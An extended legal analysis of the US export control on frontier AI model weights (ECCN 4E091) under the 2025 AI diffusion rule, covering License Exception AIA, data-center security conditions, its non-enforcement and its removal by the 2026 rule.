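In one part of the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described two separate permissions. One covered recipients located in listed countries, and BIS mentioned no security condition for it. The other covered companies from listed countries that were located elsewhere. BIS also wrote that security conditions would protect models stored "in destinations that pose heightened risks of diversion," and Munich is unlikely to be such a destination. Paragraph (a)(3) is consistent with two separate permissions, because it is headed "Additional authorization" and "also" authorizes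 certain transfers.

However, the regulation contains no basic permission for weights that (a)(3) could add to. The opening of section 740.27 authorizes transfers to listed countries only for the items in paragraphs (a)(1) and (a)(2)(i), which are chips and their software and technology. Weights are in (a)(2)(ii), which makes them subject to (a)(3). An exporter sending weights anywhere therefore had to use (a)(3) and meet all its conditions. In another passage of the preamble, which supports this stricter reading, BIS stated that it wanted the most advanced US models to be stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions," and it made no exception for allies.

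BIS probably left (a)(2)(ii) out of the opening sentence by accident, but the published text required secure storage in Germany as well as Malaysia. Lawyers and officials read the section differently. The law firm Perkins Coie told clients that an exporter of controlled weights had to ensure secure storage before using the exception, and mentioned no exemption for listed countries. King & Spalding described the exception as covering chips and weights sent "to or within" the 18 allies and partners, which omits Malaysia.

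A Census Bureau notice on export declarations, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C73* (2025), made the same omission. It created a filing code for License Exception AIA and included 4E091 among the permitted items, but the code accepted only the listed countries as destinations, so the developer could not have used it to declare a lawful shipment to Malaysia. This would seldom have mattered, because exporters file these declarations for physical shipments and not for electronic transmissions, but it would have affected a developer that sent the weights on a drive.

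### Paragraph 14: the building and its systems

BIS wrote the guidelines in supplement no. 10 for companies with Data Center VEU status, a form of pre-approval for receiving chips. It then applied three of their nineteen paragraphs to any facility that stored weights under License Exception AIA, whether or not its owner had that status.

Paragraph 14 is the longest of the three and rests on NIST 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The catalog covers everything from passwords to disaster recovery. FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services for US federal agencies, selects sets of controls from it for systems of low, moderate and high impact. The High set has about 400 controls and is for systems whose compromise could do severe or catastrophic harm. BIS required security consistent with FedRAMP High, and added nine controls by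 number:

| Control | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AC-3(7) | Access rights that depend on a person's role |
| AT-2(1) | Practical exercises in security training, such as simulated phishing |
| CA-8(3) | Penetration tests that include attempts to get into the building |
| CM-7(4) | A list of forbidden programs, which systems block |
| CM-11(2) | Software installation only by users with special privileges |
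| IR-4(14) | A security operations center |
| PE-3(3) | Guards at the facility's entrances around the clock |
| PM-3 | Provision for security in budget planning |
| PS-7 | Security rules for contractors' staff |

Two of the nine, PS-7 and CM-7(4), added little. The High set already includes PS-7, and its rule that systems run only approved programs is stricter than CM-7(4).

A facility needed an annual attestation from an outside assessor that FedRAMP recognized and that had already certified a cloud provider at the High level. The operator had to make the attestation available to BIS. The facility did not need FedRAMP authorization itself.

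Paragraph 14 also required operators to treat the weights, and any secret training techniques, as high-impact information under FIPS 199. This federal standard rates information by the harm that would follow if outsiders read it (confidentiality), someone altered it (integrity), or its owner lost access to it (availability). BIS set all three ratings to high. The confidentiality rating reflects BIS's fear that thieves would copy the weights. Protecting availability works against this to some extent, because a high rating calls for backups and an alternate storage site, and each backup of the example model would have been another controlled copy that could be stolen.

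The remaining requirements were more specific to a data center abroad. The operator needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing its chips, and hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering. BIS did not mention seizure of the weights, although an operator could erase them during a raid. The operator also had to base its security plan on a review of who might attack and how capable they were, where the facility was vulnerable, how likely an attack was, and how much harm it would do.

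For the building, BIS adopted three sections of Unified Facilities Criteria 4-010-05, the Defense Department's design standard for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. BIS banned windows in the core server areas. It also required either a roving guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system on the perimeter, with a response within 15 minutes. An operator that chose the detection system still needed guards at the entrances, because PE-3(3) requires them.

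### Paragraph 15: access to the weights

Paragraph 15 began with general cybersecurity requirements. The operator had to follow every best practice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an information sheet that the National Security Agency and its partners issued in April 2024. The sheet cites goals from the Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a set of basic protections that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote for critical infrastructure. The operator also had to take the recommended actions for each goal cited.

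The sheet sensibly recommends isolating weight storage, hardening the interfaces that access the weights, and protecting the hardware where feasible. But it is guidance for organizations that run AI systems developed by someone else. BIS made all of it a condition of lawful export without explaining how an operator could prove compliance with advice to do something "as feasible."

The operator also had to log usage, including use of outside APIs and fine-tuning tools. BIS then added three rules specifically for 4E091 weights.

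**Dedicated devices.** The weights had to be on devices that no other organization used and that held no other organization's data. A cloud company could not put the example model on a storage server shared among customers. The rule is harder to apply to the chips that run the model, because their memory holds the weights and a customer's prompt at the same time. BIS wrote about where the weights were "stored," so the natural reading is that it meant the storage devices and not the chips. If the rule had covered the chips too, nobody could have sold access to the model from abroad.

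The operator had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights. For each one, it had to determine the output rate the interface needed to do its job, monitor the actual rate, and cap it at that level. Because weights files are very large, a cap on output could stretch a theft over months, giving the operator time to notice.

If an interface's permitted rate would allow the weights to be extracted within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow API, such as one that answered prompts or ran fine-tuning jobs, and had to secure that API against attempts to extract the model.

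The six-month test gives a number. Suppose the example model has 1 trillion parameters in all and each takes two bytes. The file is 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 2 terabytes, and six months is about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds:

(2 × 10^12) ÷ (1.58 × 10^7) ≈ 127,000 bytes a second

A token of English text is about four bytes, so an interface generating more than about 32,000 tokens a second would have exceeded this rate. A popular chatbot easily produces more than that across all its users. For such a service, the cap alone gave little protection, and security depended on the narrow API. Without a cap, a 10-gigabit network connection could transfer the whole file out in less than half an hour.

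BIS did not specify which version of the file to measure. Quantizing the weights to four bits shrinks the file to a quarter of the size, and if a thief would settle for that version, the limit falls to about 32,000 bytes a second. BIS also made no exception for internal connections. A server has to load the weights from storage onto its chips, usually within minutes, but read literally, the rule required a narrow API on that connection too.

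### Paragraph 18: the staff

Paragraph 18 required a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center or its systems. The operator had to check people with unescorted access to the site against US sanctions lists and exclude any who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in Macau or an arms-embargoed destination, or for a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties subject to special restrictions. Those who had worked for any other company based in those places needed extra vetting for continuing ties.

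BIS tested employment history, not nationality. A Chinese citizen who had spent her whole career in California could have passed. A naturalized German who had once been a conscript in the Iraqi army could not, because Iraq is an arms-embargoed destination. The test counted past employment at any rank, no matter how long ago.

The detailed rules appear to have covered the wrong people, because they applied to unescorted access to the data center, which suggests physical presence. An engineer who logs in from another country may be much better able to copy the weights than a technician who replaces fans, but only the general vetting plan clearly covered the engineer.

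The operator also needed a program to detect and manage insider threats, based on CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*. Paragraph 18 referred to personnel requirements in paragraph 13, which dealt with foreign ownership and influence. Section 740.27 did not list paragraph 13 as a condition, so an exporter could reasonably have ignored the reference.

### How secure this would have been

The paragraphs list measures and do not name the attacker they should stop. The research organization RAND took the opposite approach in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues. They defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each could probably defeat:

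1. amateurs
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. standard operations by the most capable state hacking agencies
5. those agencies' top-priority operations

BIS's requirements overlap considerably with RAND's advice, which included hardening the interfaces to the weights, running an insider threat program and building several layers of defense. RAND also recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. BIS required dedicated devices but did not limit the number of copies or the number of people who could access them.

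BIS's requirements differ more from RAND's recommendations at the top of the scale. RAND recommended confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted even while a chip is using them, but BIS did not require it. To defend against the strongest attackers, RAND also recommended physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. BIS let operators enforce their output limits in software, which an attacker who controls the system might switch off.

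A facility that met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 would probably have been closest to RAND's security level 3, with a few measures aimed higher. That is well above ordinary commercial practice. But BIS mainly feared diversion to countries such as China, whose agencies are the kind of attacker that levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop. RAND thought AI companies would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

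### The eight months before the security rules

BIS set May 15, 2025 as the compliance date for most of the 2025 rule, but gave data centers until January 15, 2026 to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. Under this schedule, a US developer with servers in Malaysia had to comply with most of the rule eight months before its data center there had to meet those three paragraphs.

- Until May 15, 2025, the developer did not have to comply with 4E091 and could copy the weights to Malaysia freely.
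- From May 15, 2025, it needed License Exception AIA or a license. It had to meet the headquarters and location conditions, but the security paragraphs were not yet due.
- From January 15, 2026, the Malaysian facility had to meet the security paragraphs as well.

Under a stricter reading of the middle period, nobody could have used the exception for weights until a facility complied with the three delayed paragraphs. BIS did not delay section 740.27, which required a facility that "complies" with those paragraphs, and in the preamble it described the exporter as making sure that security measures were already in place.

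The lenient reading is better. Paragraph 8 of the guidelines let validated data centers store 4E091 weights if they complied "by January 15, 2026." The delay would have had little point if it did not help anyone who stored weights. Still, the exporter had to consider where the weights *would* be stored, so a developer that exported in December 2025 to a data center with no prospect of complying by the deadline would have been taking a risk.

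BIS did not explain what would happen to copies of weights already abroad when the date arrived. A developer whose Malaysian site failed the assessment could have deleted the weights, moved them to a better facility or applied for a license. Deleting them was easiest if the developer had another copy. It is less clear whether a copy made before May 15, 2025 became unlawful, because the developer had not relied on the exception to make it. The rule's saving clause did not resolve this, since it dealt with goods already "aboard a carrier."

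The eight-month period would also have been awkward for BIS, which had justified the whole control by the danger of a single diversion. During that time, a company from a listed country could have put the most advanced models in almost any country without meeting a specific security standard. The delay gave operators time to hire assessors and alter buildings, but BIS could have reduced the risk by immediately applying the cheaper measures, such as dedicated devices and logging.

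### Data Center VEU status

BIS created Data Center Validated End-User (VEU) status in a rule published on October 2, 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), three months before it created 4E091. The owner of a data center undergoes a detailed review of its security, customers and corporate ties. If BIS approves, exporters can send it chips without a license for each shipment. BIS expected about ten applications.

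The 2025 rule split the status into two types. Companies based in listed countries could seek universal status, a single approval for sites around the world. Companies based elsewhere, except in Macau and the arms-embargoed destinations, could seek national status, which required a separate approval for each country.

Storing weights under License Exception AIA did not require either form of validation. A validated company had to follow all the guidelines in supplement no. 10, while a facility that only stored weights had to meet three of its paragraphs. Those three did not include paragraph 3, which barred validated companies from depending on advanced networking equipment from Chinese suppliers, or paragraph 13, on foreign ownership. A building could therefore have failed to qualify as a validated site for American chips and still have been allowed to store the weights of an American model.

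### Whether VEU status covered weights

Validated status might have offered a second way to receive weights without a license. The answer turns on section 748.15(c), which lists the items a validated data center can receive. The 2025 rule amended much of section 748.15 but not paragraph (c), so the October 2024 wording in the Federal Register still applied. An item was eligible if it met these tests:

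- It was on the Commerce Control List and needed a license for the destination.
- It was not a "600 series" item, a category made up mostly of military goods.
- BIS did not control it for missile technology or crime control reasons.
- It was "necessary for a data center."

4E091 weights met every condition except perhaps the last. A data center needs chips, servers, cooling and network equipment, but it can operate without any particular model. However, a site built to serve one model is useless without that model's weights, and the section covers technology as well as equipment.

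Other documents provide evidence on both sides. The Census Bureau's notice on the VEU filing codes, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), allowed national validated companies to receive all items except the categories excluded by section 748.15(c), so it did not exclude 4E091. But in the 2025 preamble, BIS discussed validated status only as a way to get chips. BIS also wrote that AIA was the only license exception for weights, but VEU status is a separate kind of authorization, so this does not settle the question.

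The status probably did not cover weights by default, because an applicant had to list the items it wanted by ECCN and BIS stated the approved items in its letter. A validated company had no authority to receive weights unless that letter included 4E091. If an applicant had asked for 4E091, BIS could have refused on the ground that a data center does not need it.

Even a generous BIS could not have changed much, because paragraph 8 limited where a validated company could store 4E091 weights. It allowed storage at facilities in listed countries. It also allowed storage at facilities elsewhere, except in Macau and the arms-embargoed destinations, if a company from a listed country owned or operated them. The companies that could store weights at their own sites outside the listed countries were therefore mostly the ones that could already use License Exception AIA.

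### Three data centers

The following cases apply the rule, as written, to the example model after January 15, 2026. B is low enough that 4E091 covers the weights.

| Recipient and site | Headquarters in a listed country? | Could it use License Exception AIA? |
|---|---|---|
| US developer's own servers in Malaysia | Yes | Yes, if the facility met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 |
| US cloud company's site in the United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
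| Emirati company with national VEU status, at its own site in Abu Dhabi | No | No |

#### The developer in Malaysia

The developer arranges an assessment of the building, puts the weights on dedicated devices and vets the staff. It does not have to notify BIS before sending the weights.

The case is harder if the developer rents space from a Malaysian landlord. Paragraph 14 applies to the facility, so the developer needs the landlord to provide the guards, remove any windows and admit the assessor. The landlord's technicians need vetting if they can enter unescorted. BIS might also regard the landlord, which is headquartered in Malaysia, as a recipient of the weights if its staff could access them. Encrypting the stored weights and locking the servers in a cage that only the developer has keys to would have greatly weakened the argument that the landlord was a recipient.

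The chips need their own authorization because License Exception AIA covers chips only at sites in listed countries. The developer could seek universal VEU status or a license, or use a separate exception for small orders, which allowed about 1,700 advanced chips a year. That would be plenty for a modest service, since the example model's 2 terabytes fit in the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A working system would need somewhat more memory.

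#### The cloud company in the Emirates

The developer now sends the weights to an American cloud company, which will run the model for customers in the Gulf. The Emirates are not under an arms embargo and the company is American, so License Exception AIA is available.

BIS's drafting is also unclear about local subsidiaries, through which many cloud companies operate. Under section 740.27, a subsidiary headquartered in Abu Dhabi qualifies if its ultimate parent is American. But section 740.2, which limits the use of all license exceptions, has a separate rule for a group of destinations that includes the Emirates. That rule preserves License Exception AIA for weights sent to "entities headquartered in" listed countries, and does not mention parents. The subsidiary could have argued that the more specific section should prevail, but a cautious company would have had the American parent hold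 the weights.

BIS barred a company with universal VEU status from installing more than 7 percent of its total AI computing power in any one country outside the list, or more than 25 percent in all such countries together. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with a million identical chips, for example, could put up to 70,000 in the Emirates.

Those chips could run the model for API customers. They could also fine-tune it, using up to 25 percent of the operations in its original training:

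0.25 × (3 × 10^26) = 7.5 × 10^25

If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 70,000 chips would take about 31 days to perform 7.5 × 10^25 operations. The company could not train a new 4E091 model there without BIS's permission.

An Emirati ministry could use the model through the cloud company's API. The cloud company would have needed a license, subject to the presumption of denial, to give the ministry its own copy of the weights or control of the servers that held them.

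#### The validated Emirati company

The Emirati company has passed BIS's review and follows all of supplement no. 10, including paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. Its national status allows it to have about 950 million TPP of chips in the Emirates by mid-2025 and about 5 billion TPP in 2027. At 15,800 TPP per chip, that is roughly 60,000 chips by mid-2025 and 320,000 in 2027.

The company still cannot receive the example model. It cannot use License Exception AIA because its headquarters and ultimate parent are in Abu Dhabi, and paragraph 8 bars it from storing 4E091 weights at a site it owns and operates outside the listed countries. This would be true even if its data center were next door to the American cloud company's and had the same guards and assessor. BIS would have allowed the company enough chips to train a 4E091 model, provided it promised not to train one there.

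The company might instead offer its building to an American developer. This seems possible under section 740.27, because the American developer is the recipient and the section sets no ownership requirement for the facility. But paragraph 8 requires a company from a listed country to own or operate the facility, so the Emirati company would have to hand over operation of the site, or perhaps of a separate hall within it, to the American developer.

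### Cost and feasibility

BIS did not estimate the cost of complying with the security paragraphs. Its figures in the 2025 rule cover paperwork, such as an average of 1.5 hours for a submission about a license exception, but not assessors, guards or building work. The largest cloud companies would have had the least trouble complying, because they already run services at the FedRAMP High level for the US government. They would still have had to extend those practices to sites abroad, with different staff, landlords and suppliers.

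The Munich hospital is a better test of whether the conditions were reasonable. If the security paragraphs applied inside listed countries, the hospital needed around 400 security controls, a round-the-clock guard and an annual visit from an American-accredited assessor to run one model on its own computers. Few hospitals would have considered doing this. BIS could reply that the hospital did not need its own copy, since it could use an API or have a cloud company host the model in Germany. That is fair for most uses, but it would have left large cloud companies as almost the only practical hosts for advanced models abroad.

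A shortage of assessors could also have delayed attestations. BIS accepted only organizations with experience certifying a cloud provider at the High level, and every site needed a new attestation each year. The eight-month delay would have helped with the first round of attestations. Relatively few companies had models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and each could have stored them at a handful of sites, so the shortage might never have become serious.

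European employers might have had legal difficulties with paragraph 18. Excluding a technician because he once worked for a foreign government is easier to defend at a defense contractor than at a commercial data center, and privacy and discrimination laws limit what an employer can ask. BIS did not say what operators should do if local law forbade the checks. Operators could have avoided part of the problem by escorting such staff, because the exclusions applied to unescorted access.

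Someone worried about theft, as IAPS was, could argue that the paragraphs required too little. RAND's work suggests that a determined state might have stolen weights even from a fully compliant site. BIS could not easily have required more in January 2025, because some of the technology needed for RAND's highest security level did not yet exist. It could have planned for stronger requirements later, but paragraph 15 referred to version 1.0 of CISA's goals and a single information sheet from 2024, so BIS would have had to amend the regulation as methods of attack improved.

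BIS also lacked a good way to check compliance. It could demand an assessor's attestation, but because exporters did not have to report transfers of weights, it might not have known which data centers to ask. A short notice for each new site, like the one BIS required 180 days before a universal VEU received chips at a new data center, would have been little burden on exporters. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, the government's online text, still had the original conditions for weights on August 7, 2026, almost seven months after the security paragraphs were due to take effect.

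## How the control stood from January 2025 to its removal in November 2026

BIS never held an exporter to any of these conditions. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the 2025 rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. But 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so the written law differed from BIS's practice for most of the time the entry existed.

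| Date of the transfer | Was 4E091 in the EAR? | Did the exporter have to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 13, 2025 | No | No |
| January 13 to May 14, 2025 | Yes | Not yet |
| May 15, 2025 to November 18, 2026 | Yes | On paper, but BIS was not enforcing it |
| From November 19, 2026 | No | No |

The first two dates come from *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The 2025 rule took effect two days before its publication in the Federal Register and set a later date for compliance. The security requirements for data centers had an even later date, January 15, 2026, during the period when the rule was not enforced.

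### The announcement of May 13, 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler called the previous administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive." BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, at some later point, a replacement rule.

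BIS did not mention model weights in the announcement. The three guidance documents it issued the same day covered Huawei's chips, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and the diversion of chips through supply chains. The complaint about second-tier countries was mostly about chips, so BIS could have dropped the country quotas for chips and kept a control on weights. It gave no reason for abandoning both.

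It was also unclear what BIS had done. The web version of the press release said Commerce "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it "initiated" one. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department had already rescinded the rule. The PDF was more accurate, because an agency must issue another rule to remove a regulation. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun that process and that the 2025 rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

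The announcement gave industry much of what it had asked for. In *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, Morrison Foerster expected it to open up work on AI with countries that the 2025 rule would have restricted, but warned of extra checks on customers. A later supporter's investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), called the control on model weights "a classic central-planning overreach" that pushed allied governments toward other hardware suppliers. Gayed cites no government that changed suppliers because of that control.

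In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress.

### Was the 2025 rule still the law?

Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress can then use a fast procedure to vote the rule down. Commerce argued that its press release was not a final action and only described to the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

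GAO answered on May 12, 2026, and treated the press release as two acts. The planned rescission was not yet final, so GAO had nothing to review. The order not to enforce the 2025 rule was final and applied to every company, and Commerce had not presented it as a draft or asked for comments. The Act exempts an agency's internal procedures if they do not substantially affect outsiders, but GAO found that this order "directly affects licensing and the regulatory treatment of AI model weights." The order was therefore a rule that Congress should have received, and the 2025 rule was still legally in effect.

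Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record, but it had little practical force. Matt Rosenbaum and Manny Levitt of the law firm Holland & Knight pointed out that GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, and in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) they thought the decision had mainly added to the confusion. Even if BIS had submitted the order, Congress could have overturned it only with a resolution that the president signed or that Congress passed over his veto.

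BIS planned to "rescind portions" of the 2025 rule and issue a simpler framework, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported a new target of the end of the fiscal year in September, which BIS missed by seven weeks.

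### Legal exposure and lawyers' advice

A developer that sent 4E091 weights abroad in this period without a license or license exception violated a regulation that was in force. The law firm Pillsbury gave two reasons to take such violations seriously even though BIS was not enforcing the rule.

The first was time, since the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. A transfer in June 2025 therefore stayed open to penalties until June 2030, well into the next presidential term. The company would have had a strong defense, that it had relied on a public statement by the agency in charge. Pillsbury thought companies could arguably make that case, but the defense would not have guaranteed immunity.

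The second was General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing with an item while knowing that someone has violated the EAR in connection with it or is about to. This includes storing, using, servicing and forwarding the item. A cloud company that hosted an unlicensed copy of the example model, or a contractor who fine-tuned it, could have been liable along with the developer. The risk is greater for weights than for chips because people routinely copy and modify weights when they use them.

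In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that "bona fide operators" of data centers did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice." It did not define the phrase or extend the assurance to weights.

That guidance was mainly meant to correct a misunderstanding about how far non-enforcement went. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to any company based in an arms-embargoed destination or Macau, wherever the chips were going. The 2025 rule had moved part of this requirement into a new worldwide one, and some exporters wondered whether BIS had stopped enforcing the old requirement along with the new. BIS was still enforcing the old requirement. But it had no specific license requirement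 for weights before January 2025, so non-enforcement of 4E091 had the same effect as having no entry for them.

Kirkland & Ellis (2025) had told clients at the start that the earlier rules remained in effect. Baker McKenzie gave similar advice after the GAO decision, which it believed did not change the position of companies exporting under those rules. Pillsbury was more cautious and recommended that exporters of covered weights keep checking their transactions against the 2025 rule. Rosenbaum and Levitt warned clients not to treat non-enforcement as "a blanket safe harbor," though they were discussing chips for Chinese-owned companies.

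For weights, Pillsbury's advice was the better guide because following it usually took little effort. A developer moving a model to its own servers in Ireland could record the number of operations used to train it and note whether License Exception AIA would have covered the transfer. The choice was harder for a transfer that BIS would have presumed to deny. The company could apply for a license under a rule that BIS had disowned, keep the weights in the United States and offer an API, or make the transfer without a license and accept a small risk for five years.

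### What the 2026 rule removed and kept

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the 2026 rule in mid-November, and it took effect on publication, November 19. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The text mostly uses "super intelligence," or SI, which an executive order had substituted for "artificial intelligence."

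The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered the rescission in three sentences of its summary, none of which is about weights. BIS wrote that it was formalizing what it had announced in May 2025. The rescission affected each provision as follows.

| Provision | What it had done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 | Described the controlled weights | Removed |
| Weights requirement in section 742.6 | Required a license for every destination | Removed |
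| Section 734.9(l) | Brought weights trained abroad under the EAR | Removed |
| Red flag 28 | Told cloud providers to question foreign customers | Removed |
| Definition of "model weights" in section 772.1 | Defined the term for the EAR | Removed |
| License Exception AIA and supplement no. 5 to part 740 | Allowed some transfers without a license; named the listed countries | Removed |
| License Exception LPP | Allowed small chip orders | Removed |
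| Data Center VEU provisions in section 748.15 | Gave vetted data centers advance approval | Removed, but the extent is unclear |
| License Exception ACM (Advanced Compute Manufacturing) | Allowed some chip transfers for manufacturing and related work | Kept |
| Worldwide scope of section 734.9(h) | Brought advanced chips made abroad under the EAR | Kept |

Morrison Foerster reports the last two results and confirms the removal of 4E091 and several license exceptions. The other details come from Gayed, who was writing for investors, not exporters. He is ambiguous about Data Center VEU status, writing in one place that BIS removed the "framework" and in another that it erased the "cap structure." The difference matters because the status predates the 2025 rule, which added the caps. Removing the caps would restore the original program, while removing the framework would end it. A data center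 owner should read the current section 748.15 before relying on either version.

Section 734.9(h) remains but section 734.9(l) is gone, so a foreign laboratory's chips and model weights are now treated differently. The French laboratory's chips are still subject to the EAR wherever they go, but the weights it trains on them generally are not, unless it brings the weights into the United States or another rule covers them. Chip buyers also no longer have to make a promise about renting out computing power for 4E091 training, because that promise was a condition of License Exception AIA, which was removed too.

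### A control on computing instead of weights

The 2026 rule's main new control, section 744.24, applies to chips and servers. An exporter needs a license if it knows that they will go into a data center supplying more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed destinations or Macau, or to companies whose ultimate parents are based there. At about 15,800 TPP per chip, that is roughly 760 chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, reaching the old threshold would take more than ten years:

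10^26 ÷ (760 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds

A Chinese company renting less than the limit therefore could not train a model of that size in any useful time at one data center. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds together data centers linked to work as one, though a customer might still divide its work among unconnected providers. BIS reviews license applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts for users. Data centers that already supplied more than the limit have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

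Before this rule, BIS treated remote computing much more leniently. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that policy to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. Section 744.24 works around that opinion by attaching the license requirement to the hardware.

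The section covers the chips and servers and their associated software and technology, but not a language model's weights, which are not technology for making or operating a chip. With 4E091 gone, the chip controls do not prevent anyone from transferring a finished model. The removal may matter little for ordinary sales, since few developers want to give a rival the weights of their best model. It matters more for copies that developers keep at foreign data centers, because no export rule specific to weights now sets a security standard for them.

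The 2026 rule is an interim final rule, so BIS can still revise it. Comments close on January 19, 2027.

### What still governs unpublished weights

Unpublished weights that are in the United States or of US origin remain subject to the EAR. Now that 4E091 has been removed, they are normally EAR99, the catch-all designation, unless another entry describes them. Another entry might apply if a developer built a model specifically to design controlled equipment. EAR99 items can be sent to most of the world without a license, so a US developer could apparently send the example model's weights to an ordinary company in China if none of the following restrictions applied.

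**End users.** Part 744 of the EAR restricts transfers to particular parties, including those on the Entity List. For most companies on that list, the license requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. Exporters have to check who the customer is, beyond the name on the contract. Miller & Chevalier describe the case of Cadence Design Systems, which sold chip design software and other items to a Chinese customer that was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, a listed party. BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know of the alias. The company pleaded guilty in the parallel criminal case and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million.

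In September 2025, BIS also extended these restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended the change until November 10, 2026. The change may now apply to weights sent after that date, depending on whether BIS has postponed it again.

**End uses.** Part 744 also requires a license if the exporter knows that an item is for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, or for military intelligence in certain countries. This requirement comes closest to addressing the dangers that BIS cited when it created 4E091. But it depends on what the exporter knows about one recipient's plans, and a general-purpose model sold for an innocent purpose can help with a weapon years later. 4E091 applied to capable models regardless of their intended use.

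**Embargoes.** US restrictions on Cuba, Iran and North Korea cover nearly all goods and technology, and Treasury Department sanctions apply alongside the EAR. BIS eased restrictions on Syria in September 2025 with a license exception for EAR99 items, subject to the end-use and end-user rules. Weights that formally needed a license for export to Canada in October 2026 could therefore apparently be sent to Syria in December without an individual license.

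**Support by US persons.** Americans also need permission to support certain weapons and military-intelligence activities, and this requirement can apply even when the item involved is outside the EAR. It still binds an American engineer at the French laboratory, although the laboratory's weights no longer fall under section 734.9(l).

The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), issued with the May 2025 announcement, explained how some of these rules apply to AI. It described three activities that may need a license if the person involved knows that the resulting model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence: supplying chips to a cloud provider that will train models for companies based in arms-embargoed destinations or Macau, transferring chips already abroad for that purpose, and, for US persons, giving any support to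 such training. BIS added that it might put a foreign company on the Entity List for such training even if the company had broken no rule.

The statement concerns chips and services, and BIS did not list the transfer of weights, but the third activity could still include such a transfer. A US developer is arguably supporting the training of a new model if it gives a Chinese company its weights as the starting point for further training, or uses its own model to generate training data for that company. The developer would also need to have "knowledge" of the prohibited use, in the EAR's broad sense.

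A newer federal measure may also affect transfers abroad. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. The administration then drew up a framework for AI models but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system and lists among its unknowns which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer planning to give its weights to another government would have to ask the administration, because the EAR alone would not determine whether the transfer was allowed.

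### One transfer on two dates

The developer of the example model wants to put a copy on a Brazilian firm's servers in São Paulo. The firm has no foreign parent, is not on any restricted list and will use the model for customer service. B is low enough that Note 2 does not exclude the weights.

In June 2025, 4E091 covers the file, so sending it to Brazil is an export that needs a license. License Exception AIA is unavailable because the firm's headquarters are in Brazil, and BIS would presume denial if the developer applied for a license. But BIS has told its officials not to enforce these rules. If the developer sends the weights anyway, it violates the regulations but faces almost no immediate risk, and it should keep its records until at least June 2030.

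In December 2026, the weights are EAR99. The developer screens the firm and its owners, asks about the model's intended use, finds nothing that triggers part 744, and sends the weights without a license. The 2026 rule's removal of the entry does not by itself retroactively authorize the June 2025 transfer, though a penalty for it now looks very unlikely.

In December 2026, the firm can receive the weights freely, but a supplier has to apply to BIS for a license to ship it the advanced chips to run them. BIS now requires a license to send such chips to Brazil, and the exemption for US companies does not cover this firm. In June 2025, BIS was not enforcing a license requirement for sending the firm these chips.
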